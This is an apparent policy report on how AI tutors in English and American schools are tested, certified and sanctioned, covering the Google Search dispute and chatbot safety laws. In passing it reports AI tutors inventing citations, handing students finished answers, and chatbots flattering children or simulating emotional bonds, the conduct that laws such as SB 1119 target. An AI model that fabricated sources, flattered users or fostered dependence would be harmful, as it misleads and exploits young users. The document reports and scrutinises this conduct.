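A test measures a particular combination of model, system prompt, filters and course material. If the supplier changes any of these, students are using a product that hasn't been tested. SHAPE's results show that even two models from the same developer can differ widely. If a supplier switched from Claude Opus 4.5 to the smaller Haiku 4.5 to save money, its tutor would score slightly better at withholding solutions, but the share of qualified students who got a solution would fall from 99% to 39%.

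Small changes to the system prompt can also change how a tutor behaves. Pisan's tutor invented citations because of an instruction meant to make it more accurate. Kasneci and Kasneci caution that the rates they report may vary with the model version, the prompt and the settings. They recommend that schools and suppliers keep monitoring a tutor after introducing it.

The Department for Education's clause on testing new versions before release dates from its 2025 *Generative AI product safety expectations*. Suppliers can follow it easily when they choose the new model themselves, but it is harder to follow when the model's developer updates a model without changing its name. Suppliers can reduce this risk by using a dated version, as Hossain and colleagues did with the July 18, 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini, but only until the developer retires it.

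The supplier can then rerun its scripts on the replacement, preferably with some new conversations that nobody has used to tune the tutor. It should keep the same judge, or score some old transcripts with both the old and new judges. Otherwise, a change in the results might come from the judge and not from the tutor. A published result should give the date, the model and system prompt versions, and the number of conversations, so that a school can check whether the result still applies to the tutor its students are using.

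## Who checks the suppliers?

A supplier in England can declare that its product meets the Department for Education's standards without showing its test results to anybody. No outside body checks this self-declaration, and for many AI tutors in English schools it is probably the only evidence about behavior that a school will see.

### Suppliers' own tables

Teachmate, which says that more than 380,000 educators use its AI tools, has published an 11-row table. For five rows, including filtering, mental health and cognitive development, it says that the heading applies only to products students use and that its own product is for teachers, which seems a fair reading of the standards. Its evidence for the other rows is mostly its own statements and links to its own policies. The heading on manipulation does cover tools for teachers, and there Teachmate states that it uses no social pressure,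 dark patterns or advertising. It does not mention flattery or unjustified confidence, which are also on the ministry's list and matter to a teacher who asks whether a worksheet is any good.

Third Space Learning has a harder case to make because Skye, its spoken math tutor, talks to children as young as seven. The company's main claim is that Skye is "closed-loop," meaning that it teaches only from lessons the company's teachers have written and cannot generate free-form content. If so, many of the risks in the standards hardly arise. But the company's guide does not explain how a tutor that holds a spoken conversation can respond to an unexpected remark without composing anything. A school would learn more by spending 20 minutes trying to make Skye misbehave than by reading the guide. The guide does describe one such attempt. A student asked Skye about its favorite film and, according to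 the school's head of math, Skye just went back to the task.

Third Space Learning's guide says that Skye prompts students to attempt a step before it offers a hint, and that a student "can't get it to do the work for them." The guide does not report how often Skye gives answers away. It also says that each lesson follows an "I do, we do, you do" sequence, which normally means that the teacher demonstrates the method first. That is probably good for beginners, but it is hard to reconcile with the ministry's default against complete worked examples, and the guide does not discuss the conflict.

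Two of the three research figures that Third Space Learning cites, up to five months of extra progress and a gain of 0.37 standard deviations, are for tutoring in general. The third is for Skye, whose students went from 34% correct at the start of a session to 92% at the end. The company acknowledges that this measures learning within a session and not long-term attainment.

The summary table also describes the company's governance as "DfE-audited." According to the fuller answer, the ministry audited the company's safeguarding processes every term for four years under the National Tutoring Programme, a post-pandemic tutoring subsidy. That program ended in 2024, before the ministry had published any standards for AI products. A principal who read only the table could easily think officials had audited Skye.

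Some of the company's claims are specific enough for a school to check. Third Space Learning promises that its staff will contact the safeguarding lead within 24 hours of a flag, so a school could stage a worrying remark and time the response. The company also says that a supervisor is present in every session and that Skye directs a distressed student to the adult in the room. Since students can also log in at home, a school should ask who supervises those sessions, especially in the evening.

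### What the ministry asks of schools

In April 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the ministry was ensuring that schools and parents knew about and consented to AI features in products such as Google Workspace for Education. Minister Olivia Bailey replied on April 20 that any use of AI by students "should be carefully considered and assessed," weighing benefits and risks, according to Parallel Parliament. She added that the ministry "continues to encourage industry" to comply with the standards. A companion answer from the same day, also on Parallel Parliament, mentions support materials on safe use. Neither answer includes advice for schools to verify suppliers' claims or guidance on how to do so.

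A school that tried to check its suppliers might struggle. The EDDS Institute audited ten platforms from September to December 2025, comparing what the suppliers' documents promised with how the systems worked. Suppliers could usually produce policies, but several could not show that they had completed a data protection assessment, tested their security or put safeguarding controls in place. Good paperwork did not reliably indicate a good product, and some technically sound systems had poor governance. The institute also points out that schools and local authorities are separately assessing the same products, often without the necessary expertise.

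The institute runs an audit program, so it has an interest in concluding that schools need auditors. It also keeps the suppliers anonymous, so a school cannot use the results to choose a product. The audits dealt much more with data, security and governance than with what a tutor writes to a child.

### Outside reviewers

Teachmate and Third Space Learning each hold one outside certificate, from Cyber Essentials, a British government-backed scheme for basic computer security. At the scheme's standard level, a company answers a questionnaire on topics such as firewalls and software updates, and an assessor marks the answers without talking to the product.

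Australia has a broader assessment called Safer Technologies 4 Schools. Education Services Australia, a company owned by the country's education ministers, runs it so that schools don't each have to review the same product. Suppliers answer questions on security, privacy and online safety and attach evidence, and the assessors report on the risks. This is a sensible way to share the work, but the assessors mainly read documents, so a tutor could get a good report even if it does all of a student's algebra for them.

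Private schemes vary in how much they test the products themselves. Digital Promise, an American nonprofit, certifies AI products for education largely on the basis of what suppliers submit. Reviewers at Common Sense Media, which rates technology for families, use the products, sometimes through accounts they set up as teenagers. They don't need the supplier's permission to publish a bad rating. However, they see only the replies they happen to get, and the version they test may have different settings from the one a district has bought.

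Maryland's SB 720, enacted in 2026, supports the certification of AI tools, but FutureEd's summary does not mention any test of how a tutor converses. ExcelinEd's *2026 AI Guardrails Model Policy* (2026) is a template, and states that copy it could list suppliers as qualified after a review that need not cover behavior. Those states would have to revisit the review criteria at least every two years, but a supplier might change its model several times in that period.

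England's proposed certification scheme could be stronger because the ministry would run it and might eventually make it compulsory. The ministry proposed it after the data protection regulator found recurring compliance gaps. Lucas reports that accreditation will focus on whether products meet safety requirements. The scheme would also cover filtering tools and the management information systems schools use for their records. Officials can judge a records system fairly well from its documents and security tests, but if they judge an AI tutor the same way, they will miss most of what the four behavior headings cover. The consultation is still open, so people can propose that certifiers hold conversations with each tutor.

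### Testing as a condition of money

The British government has more influence over suppliers that it pays. In April 2026, it invited companies to join the AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme, which develops AI tutors for students aged 13 to 15 in English, math, science and foreign languages. In its announcement, *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring*, the government offered £300,000 to each of up to eight suppliers. As a condition of funding, their tools had to meet the Department for Education's product safety standards, which were issued as guidance.

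According to Kenney's *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*, the government chose all eight companies in June: Google, Pearson, Eedi, ElevenLabs, Flint, Learn Anything, Medly AI and Zero Gravity. Computer Weekly listed only six because it covered an announcement about the UK-based companies, which excluded Google and Flint. It also reports that Pearson is working with Anthropic. Kenney gives the total value as £2.88 million, but eight payments of £300,000 come to £2.4 million. Kenney's total is exactly 20% higher, probably because it includes value-added tax, which is 20% in Britain.

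#### What the government is buying

The contracts are exempt from the Procurement Act 2023, the law that governs most public purchasing, because they are for research and development. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's tender notice, *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*, states that the contracts do not include the supply of AI tutors, which the government would have to buy separately. Officials invited selected companies to apply, and others had until May 5 to ask to take part.

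Eight suppliers are helping the government design a "high-quality, all-encompassing standard" for AI tutors. The government will own the standard and share it with the rest of the market through an online reading room, while the suppliers will keep ownership of their prototypes. This division seems reasonable, and the suppliers know what is technically feasible. But their competitors may later have to meet the standard, and the eight companies have little reason to propose tests that their own products would fail.

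#### The schools

Each supplier had to apply with three or four state-funded partner schools in England. At least three had to have an above-average share of students who qualify for free school meals, the usual measure of disadvantage. The national average is 25.7%. Together, the schools needed at least 500 students in the two year groups.

The schools also needed adequate inspection results and no unresolved safeguarding problems. Trying out new software on children in a school that was already failing to protect them would be hard to defend. But the first trials will therefore take place in disadvantaged schools that are reasonably well run, and a tutor that works there may do worse where staff are too stretched to supervise it. The tender notice partly allows for this by letting the government add schools with greater deprivation or less technology from September 2026.

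#### What the trials will measure

According to *AI Classroom Tutors*, the suppliers will test how well their tools fit into the curriculum and how they can share information about students without compromising privacy. The government also plans trials in schools to measure the effect on learning, partly through the Department for Education's testbed program for education technology. These tests are useful, but they don't address whether the tutor withholds answers, flatters students or notices distress. The standards cover all three, but the government's announcement does not specify who will check that the tools meet them.

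The national benchmarks might have done this, since models are supposed to meet them before trials begin. But school trials were due to start in the summer of 2026, when the benchmarks were still at an early stage, so the first students may well have used the tools before the benchmarks were ready.

The government does not appear to have published any results yet. Susan Acland-Hood, the Department for Education's most senior official, told a parliamentary committee that there was some "quite promising evidence" for AI tutors, and that the ministry would evaluate them carefully and drop them if they did not work. But the ministry plans to offer the tools nationally by the end of 2027, which leaves little time to find out whether any gains last. The suppliers will also report on the tools' impact at the end of the pilot. An independent evaluation would be more convincing, particularly if the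 evaluators could recommend dropping the tools.

The Tutors' Association, which represents human tutors in the UK and so has a commercial interest in the outcome, wants a smaller test first. Its president, John Nichols, argues that one teacher cannot look closely at every conversation in a class. This is a fair objection to relying on teacher supervision as a safeguard, especially since Acland-Hood expects students to use the AI tutors mostly outside the classroom, such as for homework.

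#### A quality badge

Schools might eventually get a simpler signal. In Kenney's *DfE invites bids from AI tutoring pilot partners*, Alex Russell, who runs the Bourne Academy Trust, a group of schools, said he was encouraged that the government had been clear that products would be "badged in some way for quality". This is Russell's account of the government's position, and it is unclear whether he meant the certification scheme or something separate. A badge would help a principal with no time to read 13 headings, but it would need to name the version that officials tested.

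### Evidence before use

All of these checks allow schools to use a tutor before anyone independent has shown that it works. The Parabola Center's Student-First AI Policy, a model for school districts published in fall 2026, would reverse that order. A district that adopted it would require any AI product for students to meet "rigorous, evidence-based standards for safety, privacy, and efficacy" before using it, and would expect independent evidence rather than the supplier's own.

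The Parabola Center presents the policy as the next step after the bans in New York City and Los Angeles. In April 2026, more than 250 experts and organizations had called for a five-year pause on generative AI for students through 12th grade. When a pause ends, a district needs a way to decide what to allow again. Wintersmith and Rath (2026) describe the policy in *New sample policy aims to shape rules for AI use in schools* as a way to help school communities vet AI products.

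The Parabola Center distrusts suppliers' evidence partly because of their motives. It quotes an internal Google slide deck, released in court documents, on the value of reaching children in school: "You get that loyalty early, and potentially for life." The quote is a good reason to want somebody else to repeat Google's studies, though it doesn't show that they are wrong.

One objection is that almost no product could pass, and the evidence so far largely supports this. Khanmigo's gains in Tennessee were small, Google and Eedi themselves ran the trial in which LearnLM did well, and the GPT-4 tutor in Turkey prevented harm without raising exam scores. Hardly anyone has tested the rules on distress and dependence.

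Supporters of the policy can answer that this is why districts should wait. If no supplier can show that its tutor helps, a district loses little by not buying one. That argument is strong when the product is expensive and has ordinary alternatives, but weaker when a student would otherwise have no help, such as one who is stuck at home and whose parents can't do algebra or afford a tutor.

Researchers can't produce evidence about a tutor until some students use it, so a district with strict criteria needs an exception for supervised trials. A good trial also takes a year or two, and by then the supplier will probably have replaced the model. A district would then have to choose between an older version with evidence and a newer one without it, or decide how much a product can change before the old evidence stops counting.

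Under the Student-First AI Policy, a supplier without independent evidence has to wait for approval. In Florida, a district cannot refuse a supplier because of a missing study alone.

ExcelinEd's *Preparing Our Schools* describes an updated model policy with rules on educational efficacy, a section the February template left blank. Suppliers would either meet the evidence standards in the federal Every Student Succeeds Act or accept contracts that tie payment to students' results. New products could go through supervised, state-run pilots that parents can refuse. The federal standards have four tiers, from randomized trials down to a research-based rationale with a study under way. If a state accepted the lowest tier, most suppliers could probably qualify with a well-written rationale.

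Paying suppliers for results is more demanding, because a supplier whose tutor does students' homework should lose money when those students take the test. But it does nothing about simulated friendship or missed signs of distress, since neither is likely to show up clearly in test scores.

### Who can see what

Even a determined reviewer may not have access to the right information. This is roughly how it is divided when the supplier builds on another company's model:

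| | School or district | Supplier | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with students | Yes, if the product keeps them and gives access | Yes | Receives them, but its contract may limit storage and review |
| System prompt and filters | Only if the supplier shares them | Yes | Receives the prompt, but not the supplier's filters |
| Tests of the tutor | Whatever the supplier discloses | Yes | Usually not |
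| The model and its training | No | No | Yes |
| A change of model | Only if the supplier mentions it | Yes, if it chose the change or the developer announced it | Yes |

A school that sees in its records that the tutor gave away an answer can't tell whether the supplier wrote a poor prompt or the model's developer changed the model. The supplier can read its own prompt and rerun its tests, but it can only guess why the model didn't follow an instruction. The developer could investigate that, but may never hear about the complaint.

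A supplier is responsible to the Department for Education for the whole chain. It can meet that responsibility only by testing the finished tutor or by getting commitments from the model's developer, which a small company has little power to demand. The Pioneer Programme includes both a supplier that makes its own models and one that relies on another company's. Google makes its own, so it could show an examiner everything if it wanted to. For Pearson's tutor, an examiner might also need Anthropic's cooperation.

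Contracts can improve auditors' access. The Federation of American Scientists' *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails* recommends that states write model clauses giving schools the right to audit, and that states require a review of high-risk systems before schools use them. For an AI tutor, the most useful clause would give an auditor the current system prompt in confidence, a log of model changes, and test accounts that behave exactly like students' accounts. A district without such a clause can still log in as a student, paste in a homework problem and type "just tell me" to see whether the tutor gives the answer.

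## What happens when a tool breaks the rules?

If the tutor gives the answer, the district's sensible first step is to email the supplier, which can often fix a bad system prompt in a day. Sanctions matter when the supplier can't or won't fix the problem. No education authority appears to have publicly punished a supplier for what its tutor wrote to a student. But authorities have removed whole categories of software, including tutors that nobody had complained about.

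### The sanctions on paper

| Sanction | Example | Legal status | Any known use over a tutor's behavior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from an approved list | Florida's school districts | Adopted regulation; policies due by July 1, 2027 | No |
| Ending the contract | Any district with a suitable clause | Ordinary contract law | No |
| Loss of public money | Britain's program for developing AI tutors | Condition of funding since 2026 | No |
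| Fine on the supplier | EU AI Act, for banned practices | Law | No |
| State policy imposed by default | West Virginia, H.B. 5205 | Bill, not enacted | Not available |
| Suit by parents under a special law | South Carolina, H.B. 5253 | Bill, not enacted | Not available |
| Ban on the whole category | New York City and Los Angeles | District policy for 2026–27 | Yes, but against good and bad tutors alike |

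Removing a tutor from a list is the simplest response, because a district can usually do it without proving a breach. Removal disrupts any class using the tool, though districts in Florida should already have a non-AI alternative ready.

Ending a contract is harder. If the contract says the tutor will never give answers, one leaked answer is technically a breach, but courts generally let a customer end a contract only over a serious breach. A tutor that leaks answers to one restricted question in ten might or might not count as serious. A district could avoid this argument by writing a test into the contract. For example, if the tutor gives away more than two answers in 100 set conversations, the supplier would have 30 days to fix the problem before owing a refund.

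Funders can attach conditions too. The British government could presumably stop paying any of its eight suppliers whose tutor failed to meet England's standards. Section 1008.32 of the Florida statutes lets the State Board of Education withhold money from a district that breaks the board's rules. That would punish the district for a bad policy, but the supplier would lose nothing unless the district then dropped its tutor.

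The heaviest penalty is in the EU's AI Act. A supplier whose tutor infers students' emotions from their faces or voices, which Article 5 bans, risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or, for small companies, whichever is lower). Article 5 doesn't ban tutors from doing all of a student's homework, even though leaving that work to the student is the tutor behavior with the best evidence behind it.

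The West Virginia bill would impose a state model policy on any district without a compliant policy of its own by July 2027. This is a mild sanction, and a small district might welcome being spared the drafting. The South Carolina bill would let parents seek damages or a court order. The court order would probably be more useful, because a parent whose child had copied answers from a tutor all year would struggle to put a dollar figure on the harm. Parents also have a reason to act when a district doesn't, for instance because the district chose the tool and doesn't want to admit the mistake. FutureEd's tracker still listed both as bills in June 2026, after the two legislatures had finished their regular sessions, so their sponsors would probably have to reintroduce them in 2027.

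Parents can already sue under general law. In early November 2026, the parents of a 13-year-old sued Google in a California court. They allege that she made plans to end her life after months of chatting with Google's AI on a school-issued laptop, according to Slashdot's *Parents Sue Google Over AI Safety Risks On School Chromebooks* (2026), which quotes the *New York Times*. No court has tested the allegations yet. The case concerns a chatbot in Google's search engine rather than a tutor that a school had picked for teaching.

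### New York City's moratorium

New York City banned AI tutors for most students without alleging that any particular one had broken the rules. Its traffic-light guidance of March 2026 had allowed students to use AI, with caution, for research and creative projects. The school system then asked for public comment, and in June it postponed its next guidance after a backlash, according to Chalkbeat.

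On September 2, eight days before classes began, Mayor Zohran Mamdani and Schools Chancellor Kamar Samuels announced a moratorium on student-facing generative AI from preschool through eighth grade for the 2026–27 school year. It affects nearly 600,000 students, or two-thirds of enrollment, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). The policy also bars companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant, in every grade. It makes exceptions for assistive technology for students with disabilities, for students learning English and for career courses such as computer science. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons.

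High schools can apply to take part in five pilots, with at most five classes per school and 50,000 students in total. A trained educator has to supervise directly. New York City Public Schools gives the expected use per student:

| Tool | Purpose | Expected use |
|---|---|---|
| Quill | Reading closely and supporting claims with evidence | 15 minutes a week |
| Edia | Step-by-step coaching in math | 20 minutes a week, never for homework |
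| Brisk Teaching | Guided practice with texts or videos the teacher has picked | 20–40 minutes a week |
| Playlab | Apps for particular assignments; checking AI output for bias | 45 minutes a week, two assignments a term |
| Intel AI-Ready Schools | Semester-long projects on community problems | One period a week |

The city says it chose the writing and math tools because students do their own thinking when they use them. That criterion is close to a rule about how the tools must behave, but it applies only once, when the city selects a tool, and the city has published no test for it.

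In April 2027, a coalition of students, parents, educators and others will recommend what to do next. It may have little evidence to use. A student who used Edia for 20 minutes a week from October through March would have spent less than nine hours with it. The schools volunteer, so they may be more enthusiastic about AI than the schools they are compared with. If more schools apply than the city can take, a lottery would give a much fairer comparison, but officials plan to review the applications case by case.

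### How the city enforces the ban

Officials said they would discontinue 38 programs or disable the AI in them. They did not name the programs, so a parent or teacher who finds a chatbot in a reading app can't tell whether the city missed it or decided to allow it. Chalkbeat reports that officials admitted having little hard data on how much AI the schools were using.

The list of 38 was probably incomplete from the start. Gould (2026), in *NYC students face AI ban in new school year*, reports that Samuels acknowledged schools might have more AI, particularly because companies add it to existing software through updates. Samuels said suppliers "absolutely must communicate that to us," but Gould's report mentions no penalty for suppliers that don't. Mamdani said that "we trust" teachers, principals and superintendents to comply.

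Michael Mulgrew, president of the city's teachers' union, objected that this leaves teachers to work out after the fact whether their software fits the policy, and wanted the city to "start at the source." He has a point, because a teacher who can spot a new chat button may not notice that a grammar checker has started to rewrite whole paragraphs.

The mayor has promised an exhaustive review of every tool, covering safety, ethics and evidence that it helps students learn. But according to the school system's page, the review still covers only data privacy and security, and the city is committed to building the capacity to review the rest.

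The clearest penalties are for students. Officials told Gould that using AI to cheat should carry the same consequences as plagiarism, which range from a meeting with parents to suspension.

### Los Angeles

In September, the Los Angeles Unified School District went further and banned generative AI on school devices for all of its students, who number about half a million. Like New York's ban, it lasts a year and is meant to give officials time to write an AI policy, according to ABC News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (2026). The school board has a committee on AI.

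Los Angeles had already learned how little a contract can do when a supplier fails. In March 2024 it launched a chatbot called Ed, meant to guide students and parents through grades, assignments and school services. Its developer, AllHere, furloughed most of its staff within about three months, and the district switched Ed off. By then the district had paid AllHere roughly $3 million of a contract worth up to $6 million. Federal prosecutors later charged the company's founder with defrauding investors. The shutdown had nothing to do with how Ed talked to students, and even a well-drafted clause on behavior would have done little to help the district recover money from a company that couldn't pay refunds.

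The Los Angeles ban is easier to check than New York's because it applies to devices the district manages. Software can block a website on every school laptop, and anyone with one can see whether the block works.

### The argument over bans

The largest demand so far came in April 2026, when more than 250 experts and organizations called for a five-year pause on generative AI for students through 12th grade. The call has no legal force. A student entering sixth grade when such a pause began would be entering 11th grade when it ended. Supporters can argue that a shorter pause would tell us little about lasting effects, and that parents never agreed to let schools try the technology on their children. Some New York parents want the city to go further than it has. Kelly Clancy, part of a coalition seeking a total ban in the city's schools, called the high school pilots a "gift" to the technology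 industry and said they hand teachers' work to AI.

A ban is also easier to enforce than a rule about how AI tutors must behave. An adult walking past can see that a sixth grader is using a chatbot, but can't tell whether its third hint gave too much away. Students may not lose much under a ban, since AI tutors have produced only small gains in American schools so far.

The main objection to the bans is that students will keep using AI at home. Neither city's ban covers family phones, and Samuels asked parents to help keep AI out of homework. A ban on school tools removes the chatbots that give hints, but most students can still open a plain chatbot on their phones, the kind that lowered exam scores in the Turkish trial.

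Supporters of AI education told Gould that students will need AI skills after graduation, and that school is the best place to learn them because teachers can supervise. This argument is stronger for high schools than for elementary schools. New York accepted part of it by requiring two 45-minute lessons on AI for every high school student.

A ban also treats careful and careless suppliers the same, as South Korea's change of law did. A company that spent a year getting its tutor to withhold answers lost its New York middle schools as customers, as every other supplier did.

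Much of this disagreement depends on whether a good tutor at school changes what students do at home, which no trial described so far has tested. A ban harms learning if students learn from the school's tutor to ask for hints, but it makes little difference if they put up with the tutor in class and paste their homework into another chatbot at night. The second possibility looks quite likely for older students, because many students in the Estonian and Tennessee programs barely used the tutor they were given.

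### Google ties Search to AI

In November 2026, the two cities' bans came into conflict with Google, which supplies much of their technology. Chromebooks, the inexpensive laptops that run Google's software, are in about 80% of American classrooms, according to a lawsuit described in ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026). Teachers set assignments in Google Classroom, and students write them in Google Docs.

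The dispute began in August, when Google turned on Gemini, its chatbot, inside Google Classroom. Google (2026) told administrators that access was on by default for students of all ages. The company had announced the plan in June and pointed out that districts could switch Gemini off at any time, according to Education Week (2026). The change applied only to schools that already gave students access to Gemini or a related product. Still, Common Sense Media's *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* notes that nobody had asked the schools first and several administrators found out only afterward. New York and Los Angeles announced their bans within weeks.

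On November 3, Google announced that it would reverse the default for K–12 accounts. Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Search itself would be "entirely off" until administrators turned them on, according to the announcement as quoted in Schwartz's *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools* (2026). A school that wanted Search would have to accept its built-in AI, including AI Overviews, which are generated summaries above the search results, and AI Mode, in which the user converses with the search engine. A school that objected could "have the choice to not have Search on at all," said Chris Phillips, Google's vice president for education, as quoted in LA School Report's *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern Over Google’s Power in California Schools* (2026). LA School Report says the change will start in January, while other outlets say early next year or the coming months.

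Google clarified the same day that a school can refuse Gemini and Gemini Notebook and still keep Search. But it can't have Search without AI Mode and AI Overviews. Some accounts made this limit sound broader than it was.

### Google's reasons

Google's first reason is technical. Phillips told the *New York Times* that AI is now so much a part of Search that a school can't switch off AI and keep Search. This is surely true in one sense, because machine learning has helped rank Google's results for years. But New York's policy restricts only generative AI, and the AI summaries appear in a separate box, which some districts have removed without Google's help.

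Google also said that the changes "give schools more choice, not less" and that educators had asked for more control, in a statement quoted in *NYC schools’ standoff with Google over AI raises prospect of no search* (Gould, 2026). This is fair for Gemini, since schools will get no chatbot if their administrator does nothing. But a school whose policy forbids generative AI will have fewer acceptable choices for Search than before.

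The third reason is that Google is changing how the AI behaves. In schools, AI Mode and AI Overviews will use Guided Learning, which takes students through a problem step by step instead of giving "quick answers to schoolwork." Phillips (2026), in *Designing responsible AI for learning*, presents this as a way to foster critical thinking. England's standards call for roughly the same approach. The change addresses a real fault, since Common Sense Media had found that AI Mode readily completed homework for minors, according to The Next Web.

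Google, however, offered better behavior instead of the off switch that districts had asked for. This is a welcome but limited step for anyone who wants AI tutors to coach students. It does nothing for a district that has decided its third graders shouldn't converse with AI at all. Districts also can't hold Google to the promise, because the company decides what Guided Learning does and can change it. The trial in Sierra Leone tested the mode in math lessons at school, a very different situation from a child searching alone for the causes of World War I.

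### The objections

Mamdani accused Google of using "its monopoly power to force AI into our public schools." Lila Byock of the parents' group Schools Beyond Screens called the decision bullying. Los Angeles school board member Kelly Gonez said at a committee meeting on November 13 that Google was trying to hold districts "hostage" and that the timing was no coincidence (Merod, 2026, *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?*). Students, teachers and parents had protested outside a Google office in Chicago two days earlier.

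Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, objected that Google could let people turn its AI off, at least for children, as the rival search engine DuckDuckGo does. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, called Google's policy illegal under antitrust law and expected investigations. Antitrust law sometimes forbids a dominant company from making customers take a second product to get the one they want. Google would presumably answer that Search with AI is a single product, so the dispute over whether the AI can be removed also matters legally.

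CBS News' *Google faces mounting backlash for controversial AI school policy* (2026) reports that Senator Edward Markey wrote to the chief executive of Google's parent company on November 9, demanding that it drop the policy. Three Democratic members of the House, among others, asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. They argue in their letter that Google is using its dominance in search to get ahead of other AI tutoring companies by forcing Guided Learning onto students' computers. Some of those companies have to persuade districts to buy their tutors, while Google's would come with its search engine.

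### What the districts did

Los Angeles was the first of the largest districts to act. It had turned off AI Mode on student devices at the start of the school year. Members of Schools Beyond Screens LA spoke at the committee meeting on Friday, November 13, and by Monday AI Overviews had also disappeared from the district's devices. The district didn't announce the change, but confirmed it after parents found out by filming their children's laptop screens. It probably used another company's software to remove the feature, and described the step as temporary.

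Fairfax County, Virginia, developed plug-ins that remove the AI summaries from Google's results. Mongelli (2026) reports in *Google says schools must use AI or lose search* that some Long Island districts pressed for more control over students' access to AI. Others have considered switching search engines or dropping Google's products entirely.

New York City had disabled Gemini and AI Mode on students' Chromebooks, but AI Overviews kept appearing, and officials had to ask Google to remove them. Two months into the moratorium, a fifth grader who searched for "photosynthesis" could still get an answer written by generative AI. A city spokesperson said officials were contacting Google to discuss the new policy.

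On December 1, parents from eight states filed a class action against Google in federal court in Marshall, Texas. They are asking the court to order Google to "eliminate" Gemini from its education products, and are not seeking money. Google said that it gives schools control over the technology in their classrooms and that it would review the claims.

As of early December, the new policy had not yet taken effect, and Google had not withdrawn it. The company still said it could not separate Search from AI. No court had ruled, and neither federal agency had announced an investigation.

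### Who needs whom

New York City has 1.3 million Chromebooks, about 500,000 of them assigned to students. Clancy, who wants the city to leave Google, admits that this would be "incredibly difficult." But Google threatened to withhold Search, which is probably the easiest of its school products to replace. An administrator can change the search engine on a district's Chromebooks much faster than the district could move every assignment out of Google Classroom. A district could therefore refuse to give in to the threat, replace Search if necessary, and keep Google's other products.

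That would hurt Google too, because a student who uses DuckDuckGo from third grade through eighth may never form the habit of Googling things. In its own slides, Google valued the loyalty of children who start early, which also suggests why it would rather improve its AI than remove it. Even so, no single district matters much to the company. New York and Los Angeles, the two largest districts in the country, have about 1.4 million students between them, around 1% of the more than 150 million students who, according to the parents' lawsuit, use Google's products worldwide.

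Estonia is far smaller than either city, but it got written promises from Google and OpenAI. It had more than one company to talk to, and it negotiated before its students depended on the product, while New York is trying to negotiate afterward. Naveed Hasan, a member of the panel that votes on the city's education contracts, suggested contract limits to stop companies from changing software midway without permission. Such a clause would help most with small suppliers, because New York is a huge customer for them. Google gives schools the basic version of its education software for free, so the threat of a refund would not deter it. A more useful clause would let the district keep the old version until the end of the school year.

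Districts might have more influence if they acted together. If several large ones agreed to use a search engine without AI, Google would risk losing millions of young users at once, and a smaller company would have a reason to build what schools want. Public pressure seems to have changed Google's policy once before. Google turned Gemini on by default, then said about three months later, in November, that it would turn Gemini off by default.

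If the Los Angeles school district, which has half a million students, turns Google Search on in January and keeps hiding the AI summaries with its own software, Google will have to either allow this or block the software. Jack Kelanic, the district's chief information officer, told the school board's committee that the district is not bound to Google's products, and the audience applauded.

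## How do the school rules compare with laws for other chatbots?

The Los Angeles school district can block Google's AI on the laptops it manages. Districts don't manage teenagers' personal phones, so some states have put duties directly on the companies that run chatbots. State legislators had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). A few of the laws that passed contain clauses much like the school rules, and most of these laws allow fines or lawsuits.

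### Companion chatbots in California and Idaho

California's SB 243 was one of the first American laws on companion chatbots and the first with protections for minors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires an operator to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise. The operator must also publish a protocol for referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts.

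Under SB 243, an operator that knows a user is a minor must always disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the minor to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexual content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law does not prohibit a chatbot from acting as a friend.

A second California law comes much closer to the school rules. Newsom signed SB 1119, or "Adam's Law," on September 10, 2026. It bears the name of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Even OpenAI supported it, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), applies most of its duties from July 1, 2027. An operator that admits children must then take reasonable measures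 to prevent its chatbot from doing such things as:

- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- simulating romantic interest in the child
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- using praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context"
- discouraging the child from taking breaks or from telling an appropriate adult about a health or safety concern

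By default, a child can use the chatbot for one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits. England's standards don't set numerical time limits.

If a chatbot operator finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, it can either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct route to a crisis line. It must try to notify a parent if it knows that a child has seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. Lecher reported that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, which is stricter than the text.

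Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue, or their parents can sue on their behalf, but emotional harm must amount to serious distress. An operator that negligently let its chatbot flatter 10,000 children could in theory owe $50 million. But the law requires only reasonable measures, so one overly flattering reply would not by itself be a violation.

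SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's special duties toward known minors, apparently six months before the new duties begin, which may be a mistake. The law gives no separate date for the deletion, and California laws normally take effect on January 1 of the following year. If so, an operator could stop reminding teenagers to take breaks in January 2027 and would not have to start again until July.

The Idaho Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1297* (2026) became law on March 31, 2026 and takes effect on July 1, 2027. It covers chatbots open to the general public, whether or not they act as companions. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from telling a known minor that it is sentient, simulating emotional dependence, or role-playing a romance. They also may not give minors points at unpredictable intervals to keep them chatting.

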